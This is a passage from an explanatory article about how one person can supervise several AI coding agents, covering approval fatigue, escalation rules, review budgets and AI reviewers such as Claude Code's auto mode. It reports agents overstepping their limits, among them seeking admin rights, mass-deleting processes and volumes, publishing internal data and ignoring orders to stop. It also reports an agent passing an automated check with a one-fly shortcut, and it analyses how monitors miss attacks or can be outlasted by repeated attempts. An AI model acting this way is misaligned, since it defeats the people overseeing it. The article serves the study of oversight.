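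Anthropic's figures allow a guess about the effect of adding agents, but the guess depends on whether people tire from the number of prompts or from the time spent reviewing. Suppose each agent asks for approval 12 times an hour. A person with one agent reaches the fiftieth prompt after just over four hours, and a person with five agents reaches it in 50 minutes. If people tire from the number of prompts, the supervisor of five agents could drop from catching 17 percent of dangerous commands to catching 5 percent within the first hour. If they tire from the time spent reviewing, both supervisors would tire at about the same time, but the one with five agents would have approved five times as many commands by then.

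## Which decisions should an agent bring to its supervisor?

Five agents that each ask for approval 12 times an hour send their supervisor 60 requests an hour, most of them probably harmless. The agents could instead escalate only the decisions that need a person and handle the rest themselves, but this helps only if someone has chosen the right decisions to escalate.

### Grounds for escalation

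The most obvious reason to escalate a decision is the harm a mistake could do. During a long session at Anthropic, a Claude agent tried to kill processes in about two thousand places on a computing cluster, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An AI reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. Killing one process that the agent had started might take a very similar command and lose only a few seconds of work, so the harm depends more on the target than on the type of command.

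An agent should check with its supervisor before taking an action that nobody can undo, even when the agent is probably right. In an example based on Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

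Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to review them all. In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, four agents making a combined 600 tool calls an hour would take about five irreversible actions in that time. The estimate is rough because a model classified each action separately. Agents with access to live systems may also take many more irreversible actions. Agents can misjudge what is reversible, too. At PocketOS, requiring a person's approval for every deletion of a storage volume would have been safer than relying on the agent's opinion.

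Uncertainty is a good reason for an agent to ask its supervisor, because answering often takes only seconds. One agent, told to "cancel my job", looked through the jobs on a shared cluster and tried to delete the one with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else.

But an agent can bring a guess to its supervisor only if it notices that it is guessing. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that they were simulated. Software can detect some guesses without relying on the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's AI reviewer blocks a command to delete a folder if the folder's name comes from a variable whose value never appears in the conversation.

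Agents should also ask before going beyond the task. When somebody at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, a Claude agent sought a role with full administrative control. This rule is hard to apply because people don't list every step when they set a task. Someone who asks for a login fix, for example, doesn't mention running the tests. Anthropic tells its AI reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, but routine steps such as reading files and editing the project's own code don't go to the reviewer.

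The last reason to bring a decision to the supervisor is that it could affect outsiders. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, another agent at Anthropic tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Strangers can copy a published report before anyone notices, and restoring a backup doesn't remove their copies. Colleagues can be outsiders too if an agent changes something they rely on.

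Almost none of these grounds is enough on its own to justify escalating. For example, agents do many irreversible things that don't matter, such as sending a search query. A sensible rule is to escalate when the possible harm is large and at least one of the other four grounds applies. The agent or its AI reviewer also has to consider earlier steps, because an action can look harmless without them. In Hossain and colleagues' example, report.csv looked harmless but contained invoice rows that the user had said not to send. Their monitoring software can return "unknown" when its record of earlier steps is incomplete, which is also a good reason to escalate.

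Even with clear grounds for escalation, people will draw the line in different places. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, who each judged the same 125 agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45, so escalating the rest would mean 38 requests for the pragmatic reviewer and 80 for the cautious one. The reviewers were simulated, but an organisation that leaves the choice to each supervisor should expect differences of this kind.

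### Why escalating everything can reduce safety

Escalating whenever there is any doubt would be nearly right if reviewers never made mistakes. Turan counted letting a catastrophic action through as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and under that weighting the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

Turan then simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews (the load) exceeds a certain capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20 percent:

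reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (load − capacity))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is still perfectly reliable at the 20th review. Reliability falls to 0.5 at the 50th review (1 − 0.02 × 25) and to 0.2 at the 65th, where it stays however many more requests arrive.

The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through for three capacities. The agent's guard, the software that decides what to escalate, let some of them run, and the tired reviewer approved the others.

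| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through when all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets 57 percent of dangerous actions through, compared with 42 percent at the best escalation rate. Reviewing harmless requests leaves the reviewer with less attention for dangerous ones.

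Escalating fewer actions is dangerous unless the ones left out are mostly harmless. Suppose the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the list and the guard escalates a random 64 percent of all actions. By the same formula, about 59 percent of the danger gets through, compared with 52 percent if the guard escalates everything.

Attackers can also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In the simulation, this attack succeeded 40 percent of the time after only 50 routine actions when the guard escalated 88 percent of them. When the guard escalated 26 percent, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 routine actions.

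These results come from a simulation on 125 labelled actions, and no human reviewer took part. Turan chose many of the actions to be difficult and labelled them alone, so the exact percentages mean little. Turan also assumed that reviewers get worse after a certain point, so the results can't confirm it. The model leaves out breaks, which might restore a real person's attention.

Its least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17 percent of dangerous commands. If they are typical, sending the supervisor fewer requests could at best keep the detection rate near that level. To do much better, the supervisor would also have to spend longer on each request or see more of the evidence.

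### Setting a review budget

A better approach is to decide first how many minutes a day the supervisor can spend on careful reviews, and then choose the decisions that make the best use of that time. The value of a review depends on how much harm it is likely to prevent:

harm avoided per minute = chance the agent is wrong × harm if it is wrong × chance the supervisor catches it / minutes per review

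The table applies this to a day's work by a group of agents, with invented numbers.

| Decision | Times a day | Agent is wrong | Harm if wrong | Supervisor catches it | Minutes per review | Harm avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a storage volume | 1 | 2% | $200,000 | 50% | 10 | $200 |
| Email all customers | 1 | 5% | $10,000 | 80% | 5 | $80 |
| Choose a plan for a feature | 4 | 30% | $500 | 70% | 5 | $21 |
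| Install an unfamiliar package | 5 | 0.5% | $20,000 | 20% | 4 | $5 |
| Edit a file with a saved earlier version | 200 | 2% | $20 | 50% | 1 | $0.20 |

A supervisor can review the deletion, the email and all four plans in 35 minutes. Reviewing the 200 edits would take more than three hours and prevent $40 of harm.

The packages rank low even though a bad one could do a lot of damage, because the supervisor would rarely recognise it. Asking people to approve something they can't judge mostly wastes their attention. Installing the package in a sandbox would be better.

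The budget also limits the number of agents. If the decisions that the company would never leave unreviewed take 12 minutes a day per agent, a supervisor with a 60-minute daily budget can handle five agents. A supervisor with ten has to rush the reviews or skip half of them. The budget should come first because, if the agents' requests determine how much time the supervisor spends, adding a tenth agent will seem harmless until the reviews get worse.

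Turan suggests a similar policy for future work, which would escalate decisions based on the expected benefit of a review and how much attention the reviewer has left. Nobody knows yet how large the budget should be, because that depends on how a real reviewer's reliability declines, which would have to be measured in a study of people. Turan also proposes such a study.

The chance of a rare disaster is also very hard to estimate. If an agent wrongly deletes a volume 0.2 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, reviewing that decision is worth $20 a minute instead of $200, which ranks it just below the feature plans. Few companies have enough data to tell these rates apart. For the worst outcomes, a fixed list of decisions that always go to a person is safer than a ranking. Hospitals have tried such lists with residents.

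### When residents must call

*Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009) looked at 80 critical events, such as a sudden change in a patient's condition, at four teaching hospitals. Residents did not tell the attending surgeon about 26 of them. They thought a call was unnecessary for safe care in 61 of the 80 cases, but talking to an attending changed the patient's treatment in 18 of the 54 cases they discussed.

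These figures suggest that residents are poor judges of when to call, but they don't quite prove it, because the 19 calls that residents considered necessary could have included all 18 that changed the treatment.

The hospitals then agreed on a list of events that residents had to report at any hour. MDedge's *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication* describes the list, which included:

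- admission, discharge, and transfer into or out of intensive care
- cardiac arrest, a new irregular heartbeat, or an unplanned breathing tube
- a major wound complication, a significant neurological change, or an unplanned blood transfusion
- an error in medication or treatment that required an intervention
- a trainee's own concern, or a request from a nurse or another doctor to call the attending

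After the hospitals adopted the list, residents failed to report only 1 of 47 critical events (2 percent), compared with 33 percent before. Arriaga, Elbardissi and Regenbogen (2011), in *A policy-based intervention for the reduction of communication breakdowns*, also found that the number of patients no attending visited at the weekend fell by half. Attendings' input changed patients' treatment about a third of the time, a share that should have been clearly lower than before if most of the additional calls had been pointless.

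This is encouraging evidence for must-call lists. Chance can't plausibly explain the drop from 33 to 2 percent, but the study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without a control group, and residents also received training. The results show better communication rather than fewer deaths or complications.

Most items on the list are events that a nurse could also observe, so reporting them doesn't depend on the resident's judgement. A list for agents could work the same way. Software can easily enforce a rule to call the supervisor before deleting a storage volume, but a rule to call "before doing anything risky" leaves the decision to the agent. The items about a trainee's concern and a nurse's request cover unforeseen cases. An agent's list should similarly allow the agent, or another agent that sees a problem, to call the supervisor for any reason.

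### Why trainees hesitate, and whether agents do

The attendings in the Harvard study were receptive whenever residents contacted them, so unfriendly supervisors don't explain the calls that residents never made. *Preserving Professional Credibility* (Kennedy et al., 2009) draws on 216 hours of observing teaching teams at three Canadian hospitals and 36 in-depth interviews. Trainees considered how important the question was and how approachable the supervisor seemed, but they also worried that asking too often, or about the wrong things, would damage their credibility. To protect it, they argued for why the question mattered, saved questions for a good moment, or worked out a plan before asking.

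*Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research on how doctors learn under supervision, reports that clear instructions about when to call encourage trainees to ask for help. Supervisors who complain about earlier calls discourage trainees from calling again, and trainees may be reluctant to contact seniors at night.

Developers can make an agent reluctant to consult its supervisor, even though it has no career to protect. Claude Code's auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic. An instruction like this is much easier to change than a hospital's culture.

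Anthropic analyzed Claude Code before auto mode became the default and found that the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure.

The reasons for stopping are less reassuring. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 percent, and to get approval before an action in only 11 percent. In another 12 percent, it stopped to request missing passwords, access tokens or permissions, as the PocketOS agent should have done. The figures don't show how often an agent needed such access and went looking for it instead of asking. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The number of questions is therefore a weak basis for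 comparing agents, since one that often asks about minor choices such as button colours could still delete a database without asking.

Two of the trainees' strategies are worth copying. The first is to work out a plan before asking, which can let the supervisor answer in one minute instead of ten. The second is to save less urgent questions. BJGP Life suggests that trainee general practitioners decide which questions need an immediate answer and which can wait for a scheduled tutorial. A supervisor with six agents could answer routine questions in two batches, at 11 a.m. and 4 p.m., and be interrupted only for urgent ones.

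### Approving plans or single actions

An agent can ask for approval of one plan instead of making dozens of separate requests. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes changes but normally can't edit the project until the user approves the plan. The user can then let it work in auto mode, approve each edit by hand, or ask it to keep planning.

Users reject plans far more often than single actions, but approval of a plan shouldn't cover how the agent handles problems the plan didn't mention. Plan approval and escalation therefore work best together. The supervisor approves the plan, and the agent carries out the ordinary steps and submits a separate request for anything that meets the grounds for escalation.

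Those separate approvals should be narrow. In auto mode, the user has to name the specific branch before the agent can overwrite the history of a shared project. Saying "you can force-push" is not enough, and the permission normally covers a single action. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and checking again if any of them change. Otherwise the agent may carry out an action the person didn't approve.

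### Rules that users write in advance

A user can also settle some decisions before the agent starts. In theory, a rule such as "never delete anything" protects the user just as well at the end of a long day as at the beginning.

Yan's August 2026 study tested this idea. One group approved every action, another saw only the actions that an AI model referred to them, and a third, of 35 people, wrote rules before the agent's simulated day began. The people in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

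| | Approved every action | AI model referred some actions | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the request that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. It was significantly weaker than for those who approved every action, but the difference from the AI model's group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules also did not reliably save time once setup was included, though it might over a longer period.

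The main problem was that most rules still required the agent to ask. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond the request. People approved 133 of these when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is less clear why the people who wrote rules approved so much. They approved 67 percent of the requests that went too far, compared with 40 percent among people who were asked to approve each action. Part of the gap could be because rule-writers who chose "never" didn't see those requests, so more permissive people answered them. That can't explain why the rule-writing group blocked fewer actions overall. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. We can't test this with Yan's data, but people in all three groups reported a similarly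 high sense of control.

Rules have to be specific enough for people to commit to them. "Never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required, so people had reason to hesitate over broad categories. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on a user's decisions, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient. It could also show people which actions a rule would cover. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unwanted actions and no useful ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

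A company's engineers could probably write better rules than Yan's participants did, and test them before anyone relies on them. Still, the study is a good reason not to depend on a settings page alone for safety.

Software should enforce any limit that matters. Yan mentions a safety researcher who had told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and ignored instructions to stop. In Claude Code, the AI reviewer takes account of limits that a user states in conversation, but it can lose them when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for a firm guarantee, because such rules apply in every permission mode.

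### When nobody answers

Supervisors are sometimes asleep, in meetings or busy answering other agents. An agent whose request goes unanswered can wait, give up on the action or go ahead.

Waiting for an answer is the cautious default, but an agent that asks a question at 6 p.m. and gets an answer at 9 a.m. has lost 15 hours. Claude Code's multiple-choice questions can hold up work in this way, but users can set a time after which the agent continues without an answer (Tsukuboshi, 2026, *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*).

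Going ahead without a reply is reasonable when an agent is choosing between two button colours. It is a bad default for any decision that meets the grounds for escalation, because the supervisor's silence would count as approval and agents would have the most freedom when the supervisor was busiest.

Automatic continuation can also cause an agent to miss its supervisor's answer. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that the time limit could run out while they were still typing, and that the model ignored answers they submitted afterwards. This is one user's bug report, but an agent should not ignore a "no" because it arrives late.

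Claude Code has a mode for unattended work that refuses any action needing new approval but still lets the agent do whatever the existing rules allow. This suits overnight jobs, as long as the agent reports in the morning what it couldn't do. *Auto Mode*, a guide to Claude Code, describes another option, in which the session pauses at the action and resumes once someone has decided. Requests can also go to the supervisor's phone, but then the supervisor is on call at all hours, which is tiring.

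For reversible actions, Yan proposes a compromise in which a short countdown gives the user a chance to cancel before the agent acts. The countdown should be long enough for a user busy with another agent to notice it, so ten seconds might be enough when supervising one agent but could be nearly useless when supervising eight.

A reasonable policy is to let agents make minor, reversible choices themselves and record their assumptions. If an action is irreversible or affects outsiders, the agent should wait for its supervisor's approval or do without the action, and work on another part of the task in the meantime.

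### After repeated refusals

An agent that is refused an action may try something else, which is usually what the supervisor wants. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it sends the agent a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

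Three blocks in a row are unlikely to be a coincidence. In Anthropic's tests on its employees' work, the AI reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. If these errors were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries. Either the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't do, or the reviewer keeps misjudging harmless actions. Missing information about the company's systems is the usual cause of the reviewer's mistakes, according to Anthropic's documentation. A person can often tell from the blocked actions whether the agent or the reviewer is at fault.

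The limit of 20 is more likely to stop harmless work. At 0.4 percent, an agent would reach it by accident after about 5,000 checked harmless actions, which is possible in a very long session.

Without such limits, a persistent agent could eventually get a dangerous action past the reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. If each attempt had an independent 11 percent chance of getting through, the agent would have a 30 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 90 percent chance in 20. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figures are probably lower.

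In an unattended run, nobody can take over. Anthropic originally ended such runs when they reached the limit on blocked actions. Anthropic says that in the current version the agent keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This avoids losing a night's work to a few false alarms, but it also lets an agent keep trying after 20 blocked attempts. The original rule seems safer for agents that can reach live systems.

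## Do better tools and AI reviewers let one person supervise more agents?

Tunguz, who could "barely manage 4" agents, blamed the tools. Developers have since built dashboards that show which agent needs help, AI reviewers that check actions in a person's place, and coordinating agents that run the others. All three let one person keep more agents working, but they do much less to help that person notice when an agent is doing the wrong thing.

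### A dashboard for several agents

In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers at Microsoft Research, most of whom ran two to four coding sessions at once. One had sent small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud, but none of the others had run more than eight.

One of the developers couldn't remember what they had told the agent in the first window. The developers also often didn't know which session needed them, and would return to a window to find an agent stuck on an unanswered question. Unnoticed waits like these were the biggest cause of delay in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

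Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a tool for supervising several agents at once. Its planning screen warns when two tasks would change the same file or when one depends on another, and suggests which agent should do each task. A logger records each session in full and writes short summaries. A dashboard lists every task as finished, running or queued, and a task's card turns yellow and blinks when its agent has a question.

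Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried ParallelPilot in August. Each spent up to 20 minutes on a small app with the tool and up to 20 minutes on another without it, in random order. Each app had six tasks.

| Average per person | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
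| Tasks finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed them (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

People worked 63 percent faster with about one more agent. They also got much better at noticing when an agent needed attention, a gain large enough to detect easily with only 16 people. Their sense of control and their success in redirecting agents did not improve significantly, though a study this small could have missed a small improvement.

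Participants did not have to review any code. The researchers checked only that each finished task matched a real change in the program, so the 3.25 figure, much like fan-out, measures how many agents people could keep busy. When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine of the 16 saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

Some participants felt that they understood less of the work when they used the tool. Without it, they had refreshed their memory of each agent's task whenever they checked on it. With the summaries, one described "giving up my internal representation" and another was less inclined to inspect the work deeply. These are only a few remarks after a short session, but they suggest that a dashboard could let a supervisor handle more agents while lowering their detection rate.

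The dashboard flags an agent that has finished, hit an error, asked a question or stalled. An agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing may trigger none of these signals. The PocketOS agent might have triggered the error signal when its credentials failed, but Crane would have needed to find the right window and understand the problem before the deletion, which took nine seconds.

### How an AI reviewer checks an action

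An AI reviewer can check actions as fast as agents propose them. Claude Code's auto mode does this in several steps, which Anthropic described in March 2026:

1. A filter scans the web pages, files and command results that the agent is about to read. If it finds text that seems designed to hijack the agent, it adds a warning.
2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules allow it if it can't change anything, such as a file search, or if the user has approved that kind of action in advance. Auto mode ignores advance approvals that are broad enough to permit almost any command.
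3. The rules also allow edits to files inside the project, because the user can review these later with version control.
4. Nearly everything else goes to the AI reviewer, including other commands, web requests and the creation of new agents. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
5. If the first stage objects, a second stage looks at the same action again, reasons about it step by step and makes the final decision.

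The AI reviewer checks the action against a list of more than 20 things to block, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. One of Anthropic's examples of what the reviewer should block is an agent searching files for other access tokens after a login error, which is how the PocketOS deletion began.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision and keeps planted instructions from reaching the reviewer. It also partly answers the complaint by Mitchell and colleagues that supervisors depend on the agent's own account. When Anthropic tried including the omitted text, the reviewer was worse at catching agents that went too far. But without that text, if an agent cancels job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the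 agent looked up the name or made it up.

Anthropic measured the reviewer's errors on three sets of actions. "Overeager" actions are real cases in which an agent trying to help went beyond what its user wanted.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions blocked (10,000 from employees' real work) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

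The 17 percent figure represents about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

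The second stage removes most false alarms but keeps only about 89 percent of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught (83 of every 93.4). A person making this second decision instead would have to catch more than 89 percent to do better. The best group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment caught 76 percent, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of actions were different.

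The reviewer has probably improved since March. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work, then strengthened the reviewer. Its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, and the improvement held on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Those attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from its models unprompted, so the 7 percent isn't comparable with the 17 percent.

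Some decisions are too important to leave to a reviewer with any of these error rates. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code doesn't automatically approve commands that it recognises as deleting critical folders, although users can turn off this protection in the mode that skips permission checks. Such a rule works like the Harvard hospitals' must-call list, but it covers only cases that somebody has foreseen. It would have missed the PocketOS deletion because the agent sent that request to an outside storage provider.

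### How screening changes the queue

A calculation shows how much work an AI reviewer can save. Suppose each agent sends it 300 actions a day, and one in 1,000 of those is dangerous. The reviewer blocks 0.4 percent of the safe actions and misses 17 percent of the dangerous ones. A person spends two minutes on each blocked action. The 300 actions, the one-in-1,000 rate and the two minutes are invented.

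| Agents | Actions checked per day | Safe actions blocked | Dangerous actions blocked | Person's time per day | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,200 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 12 minutes | 1 per working week |
| 20 | 6,000 | 24 | 5.0 | 58 minutes | 1 per day |
| 100 | 30,000 | 120 | 25 | 4.8 hours | 5 per day |

A person who spent one minute on each action would need 20 hours a day to supervise four agents without the AI reviewer, but could get through the queue from 100 agents within a workday with it.

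However, the number of dangerous actions that get through rises in proportion to the number of agents. To let through no more dangerous actions with 20 agents than with four, a company would need a reviewer that missed 3.4 percent of them instead of 17 percent, or agents that each attempted a fifth as many.

Screening also limits the person to reviewing actions the AI reviewer has already stopped. About one in six of these is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 before screening, which should make it easier to stay alert. The person can usefully release the safe actions, but may also release a dangerous one by mistake. They can't catch dangerous actions the reviewer missed, because those never reach them.

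If a person supervising 20 agents wrongly approved 24 percent of the dangerous actions, as Hossain and colleagues' best group did, they would release 1.2 of them a day, which is more than the AI reviewer misses. People might be more careful with an action that the reviewer has already blocked, but a warning is often not enough. In a study that Long and colleagues cite, 94 percent of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, and 56 percent still accepted malicious code when a monitor warned them about it.

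Auto mode avoids much of this problem because it normally has a blocked agent try another approach and asks the user only after repeated blocks. A person's time would probably be better spent checking a sample of the actions the reviewer allowed, since nobody else is looking for those it should have blocked.

### One agent in charge of the others

A supervisor can also hand coordination to an agent. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes how this works at Cindori, a software company with no staff besides Groth. Groth used to run several agents side by side and copy messages between them. Now each product, and each area such as customer support, has a coordinating agent that does none of the building. It assigns each job to another agent and brings Groth the questions that need a decision, while fresh agents review the code. Another coordinator oversees these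 coordinating agents, follows up on stalled work, and sends Groth a digest every morning.

In two weeks, the agents merged 478 sets of code changes into one product, and in five days they merged 662 into another. Reviewing the 662 at ten minutes each would have taken Groth 22 hours a day. Groth's job is therefore closer to that of the DARPA swarm commander, who gave orders to whole groups. These counts measure the agents' output but don't measure how many mistakes they made.

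Someone who deals only with a coordinator doesn't see how the other agents reached their result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) gives an example from research on Magentic-One, a system in which a coordinator manages four specialised agents. The researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words to produce two city names, and reading those messages would take about half an hour. The answer alone doesn't show whether one agent corrected another or accepted a wrong birthplace.

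Delegation also makes it harder to tell who authorised an action. When one Claude Code agent delegates a job to another, its instructions appear where a user's message would normally be, so anything the first agent decided on its own looks like the user's request. Anthropic therefore runs the AI reviewer at the moment of delegation, when it can still compare the job with what the user said. The reviewer also checks the second agent's full history when the work comes back, in case something that agent read has hijacked it, but a problem found then only adds a warning. A person who reads "deleted the old branches as requested" in a morning digest may not know that the request came from the first agent.

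Coordinators can leave things out, too. To take an invented figure, if each layer passes on 90 percent of the problems the supervisor would want to know about, two layers pass on 81 percent. Human managers have the same difficulty, but an employee who thinks the boss has missed something can tell the boss directly.

Coordination may still be worth the loss. Groth no longer has to remember which agents are working on the same code, and a supervisor who is copying messages between ten windows probably isn't reading much of the work. A supervisor can keep part of the benefit and avoid the worst risk by letting the coordinator assign work but having each agent send requests for irreversible actions directly to the supervisor.

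*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a person supervising many agents needs help. It applies the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, which holds that a controller can keep a system within bounds only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances. One person has far fewer responses than a large group of agents has ways to go wrong. The framework therefore requires that the person's range, multiplied by whatever the tools add, be at least as great as the agents' range at its peak.

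This condition is useful for judging a tool. A coordinator that lets someone start 50 more agents increases what can go wrong, so it helps with supervision only if it increases the person's ability to respond by at least as much. But it is hard to see how a company would measure either increase, so the condition doesn't give a supervision ratio.

### The fly that stood in for the others

The strongest evidence against relying on automatic checks comes from Passi and Singh, who observed a computational biology group that tests how well coding agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average those results across the flies.

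The agent's answer was within the permitted margin, so it would have passed the automatic check. When the scientists looked at its method, they found that it had used data from a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. With a different fly, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

An AI reviewer that looks for dangerous commands would have had no reason to intervene, since the agent only analysed data it was supposed to analyse. A reviewer that looked at the method might have caught the shortcut, but only if it had been told that this laboratory considers it unacceptable.

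Another error the group described is even harder to notice. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting can shift every label by one video frame. The program runs without errors and the graphs look plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment in the fly's movement.

The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, could quickly catch some mistakes by looking at a graph of a walking fly's leg positions. The left and right legs alternate, so their lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Checking the graph takes seconds, and a person could do it for many agents. The check would probably miss a shift of one frame, though, because the legs would still appear to alternate. Software could catch that error by running the agent's program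 on a short artificial recording with known labels.

Passi and Singh studied a few cases in a single laboratory, so their work can't show how common such errors are. They do recommend that software pick out the few signs an expert needs and let people click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Ryo's graph works because Ryo knows how flies walk. A supervisor with 20 agents in fields they don't understand would catch much less with the same graphs.

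### Who checks the reviewer?

An AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agents it checks, especially if the same company trained both. If a second reviewer also missed 17 percent of dangerous actions, the share that got past both would range from 2.9 percent, if their errors were independent, to 17 percent, if they missed the same actions.

Designers can push that figure towards the lower end by using models from different companies or, as Anthropic does, by giving the reviewer information that differs from the agent's. Neither measure helps with facts that no model has. If nobody has written down that a folder holds the only copy of the payroll, an agent and ten AI reviewers could all classify it as safe to delete, although a longtime employee might know that it isn't.

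Somebody also has to supervise the reviewer. This doesn't require an endless chain of reviewers, because an AI reviewer makes one kind of decision, and a company can count its errors by replaying old actions with known answers, as Anthropic did in March. That is much easier than judging the varied work of 20 agents. However, the count is only as reliable as the set of actions tested, and 52 real cases is a small set for a product that so many people use. Companies may also overlook weaknesses in their own systems. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in one leading AI laboratory's system for monitoring its own agents.

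### A higher ratio or a different job

The number of agents per person has risen. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

People responded by building tools to see what the agents were doing and by monitoring agents in groups, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the share of this work rose from 10 to 22 percent. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) connects the study to an idea safety researchers have held since the 1980s, that automation changes the kind of work people do rather than reducing the amount. Hochstein also notes that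 the agents spent more time waiting for people than working, so even at Anthropic the tools have not removed the human limit.

Some evidence suggests that quality has held up. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic's staff deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people, so the agents' work probably wasn't full of obvious mistakes. But people reverse only the mistakes they find, so a method like the one-fly shortcut could stay in use for years.

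Better tools and AI reviewers have therefore changed the supervisor's job more than they have raised the number of agents one person can meaningfully supervise. One person can now direct far more agents, and software catches many dangerous actions that the person would have approved. But none of the studies shows that the person catches more mistakes than before. The human now mainly chooses goals, judges plans, decides unusual cases and checks that the AI reviewer works.

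People may not do this work very independently either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts study data with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis included four choices with two defensible options each, and a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip, and the agent argued honestly for its option. They chose that option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

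Both options were reasonable, so the analysts weren't making mistakes. But if an agent had argued equally well for a bad option, many of them might have followed it. A supervisor who is supposed to provide a second opinion could write down their own choice before the agent recommends one. That takes time for every decision, so they could supervise fewer agents.

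## How can an organisation test whether its supervision ratio works?

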